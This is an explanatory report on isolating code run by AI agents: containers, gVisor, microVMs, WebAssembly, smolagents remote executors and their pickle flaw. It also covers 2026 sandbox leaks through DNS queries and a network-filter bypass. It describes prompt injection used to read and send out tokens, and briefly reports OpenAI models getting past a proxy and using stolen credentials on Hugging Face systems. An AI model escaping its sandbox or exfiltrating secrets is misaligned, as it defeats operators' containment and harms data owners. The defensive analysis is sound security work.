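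gVisor partly solves the problem of a shared kernel by putting a program between the container and the host. This program handles most system calls itself, so the code in the container has fewer ways to attack the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly as a result. Modal, a hosting company, uses gVisor for its sandboxes. NVIDIA prefers it to an ordinary container but warns that its guarantees may be weaker than those of a full virtual machine.

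#### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Untrusted code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the *virtual machine monitor*, the host program that runs the machine. *MicroVMs* are small virtual machines that leave out most of an ordinary computer's equipment, so they start quickly and give attackers less to attack. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, reports that Amazon uses microVMs for two of its cloud services. The sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use them.

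*SideKernel* accepts that microVMs isolate code better than containers, but says they are harder to compare with Seatbelt, Apple's system of kernel-enforced rules. Which isolates code better depends on the attacks one expects and how well each system is built.

#### WebAssembly

A developer can compile the whole CPython interpreter to WebAssembly and have another program, the host, run it. The interpreter gets one block of memory, called *linear memory*, and can't address anything outside it. It has no access to files or the network unless the host supplies functions for them. As in PyPy's sandbox, introspection can't reach the host's frames. The interpreter can run inside the host's process because the WebAssembly runtime keeps the two memories apart.

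Even a sound runtime can't contain code if the software around it gives the code a way out. Users of n8n's Pyodide-based node, for example, could run commands on the host. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for controlling financial agents, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that malicious code stays "permanently trapped" in such a sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* suggests running Pyodide in each user's web browser, where harmful code can affect only that user. This works well for drawing charts from a user's own data, but less well for an agent that needs a company's database, because the browser would need some way to reach the database.

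Smaller versions of Python can also run in WebAssembly. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a package that Willison built around one of them, MicroPython. He had tried different sandboxes for several years and thought this one might finally have all the features he wanted. But he released it as an early test version, and his article has a section called "Should you trust my vibe-coded sandbox?" ("vibe-coded" means largely written by an AI model). Although WebAssembly runtimes have been used in browsers for years, the code that connects one to an agent may be new.

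### What remote execution costs in smolagents

smolagents lets a developer choose external isolation with one setting. If the invoice company chooses E2B, a run goes like this:

1. smolagents sends the agent's current state to a sandbox on E2B's servers.
2. The agent calls the model from the company's machine.
3. It sends the model's code to the sandbox, where ordinary Python runs it.
4. The sandbox sends the output back, and the agent passes it to the model.

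Remote executors don't use the special evaluator. The code can use all of Python, and smolagents uses the developer's list of extra packages only to install them. Hugging Face's June 2026 reference lists remote executors for Blaxel, E2B, Modal and Docker. It doesn't list the Pyodide executor introduced in version 1.20.0, which Hugging Face described as an early version and invited others to improve.

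#### Start-up time

*Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, estimates that an isolated process starts in under 10 milliseconds, a container in under 100 and a microVM in 100 to 500. Pydantic's figure for Docker was higher, so these estimates are only rough. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with that of model calls.

Reusing a sandbox saves time, but a sandbox shared by several users can carry data or harmful code from one user to the next, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new one for every session. Blaxel starts quickly by waking a machine with its memory intact, which doesn't by itself give each user a clean machine. A service can instead start a pool of clean sandboxes in advance and assign them as users arrive.

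#### Moving objects across the boundary

Separate memory makes it harder to share objects. The invoice list is easy to send because it contains only numbers, but an open database connection is hard to send because it depends on a live link between the host and the database. The company would have to offer individual operations that the sandbox can request, or give the sandbox its own connection and password.

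The remote executors used to send values back with pickle, so a returned value could run an attacker's code on the company's machine even if the sandbox worked perfectly. MITRE's *Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) records this security flaw as CVE-2025-14931.

Security databases disagree about whether the maintainers have fixed it. Aikido (2026) says version 1.25.0 fixed it by introducing a safer format and turning pickle off by default, while Snyk lists no fixed version. Hugging Face's current documentation supports Aikido's account, since it describes the same default and includes a warning for developers who turn pickle back on. But Aikido is probably wrong to list only version 1.24.0 as vulnerable. MITRE published its record of the flaw in December 2025, before version 1.24.0 came out, so the flaw must have existed earlier.

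Returning data as JSON prevents it from running as code, but doesn't make it true or harmless. The agent gives the output to its model, and that output may include text from a hostile web page, so a prompt injection can still influence the agent's next step.

#### Credentials and teams of agents

Systems with several agents can't use the basic E2B arrangement because, as Hugging Face's 2025 guide explains, they need the model's access token inside the sandbox.

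The guide's Docker example runs the code as a user with few permissions, prevents it from gaining more, and limits the container to 512 megabytes of memory and 100 processes. But the example puts the token in an environment variable, which any code in the container can read, and leaves the network on so that the agents can reach the model. An attacker could therefore use a prompt injection to read the token and send it out over the network.

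The guide advises developers to turn off unnecessary network access and keep secrets in environment variables. The company could allow connections only to the model's address. For secrets, NVIDIA gives better advice, which is to supply only the credentials the current task needs, preferably through a separate service that issues short-lived tokens and that the agent can't read directly.

Moving the whole agent into the sandbox has one security benefit. The agents in the guide's example use smolagents' default settings, so their code runs in the local executor inside the sandbox. An attacker then has to get through both the executor and the sandbox, whereas the basic E2B arrangement has only the sandbox.

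### When an isolated environment leaks

External isolation also had flaws in 2026, and several of the best-known involved the network. In March, The Hacker News reported on an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Its sandbox mode was supposed to have no network access, but it still allowed DNS queries, which turn a website's name into an address. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use these queries to send data out and receive commands. Amazon replied that the service was working as intended and told customers who wanted complete isolation to use a different mode.

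In October, researchers at another security company, AIR, reported a flaw in how Vercel Sandbox filters network traffic. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could be made to pass information to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its record of connections looked normal. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

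In both cases, the code stayed inside its sandbox and didn't gain access to the host's memory or files. An attacker could take only what the developer had put in the sandbox or what the sandbox's credentials could reach. In Amazon's case, the damage depended on the permissions the customer had given the service. By contrast, code that escapes a local executor gets the host process's memory, files and credentials.

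That difference matters only if the developer keeps important things out of the sandbox. If the invoice company copies its whole customer database into a microVM, an attacker who can send data out can steal the database without escaping. A network flaw can also lead to a larger attack. According to TechRadar, the OpenAI models that got past their proxy then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

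The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy scores the network, the file system and credentials separately from the isolation of the code. A sandbox counts as protected against data theft only if all three score at least 2. A microVM with an open internet connection can score 4 for isolating the code and still fail. The product ratings are less reliable than the method because nearly all of them are based on documentation instead of testing.

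Files can also carry an attack out of a sandbox. Developers often share a project folder with an agent, and some files in such folders contain commands that other software runs automatically. If the agent changes one of these files inside the sandbox, the commands may later run outside it with the developer's permissions. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to block agents from writing to configuration files, even in folders the agents can otherwise edit.
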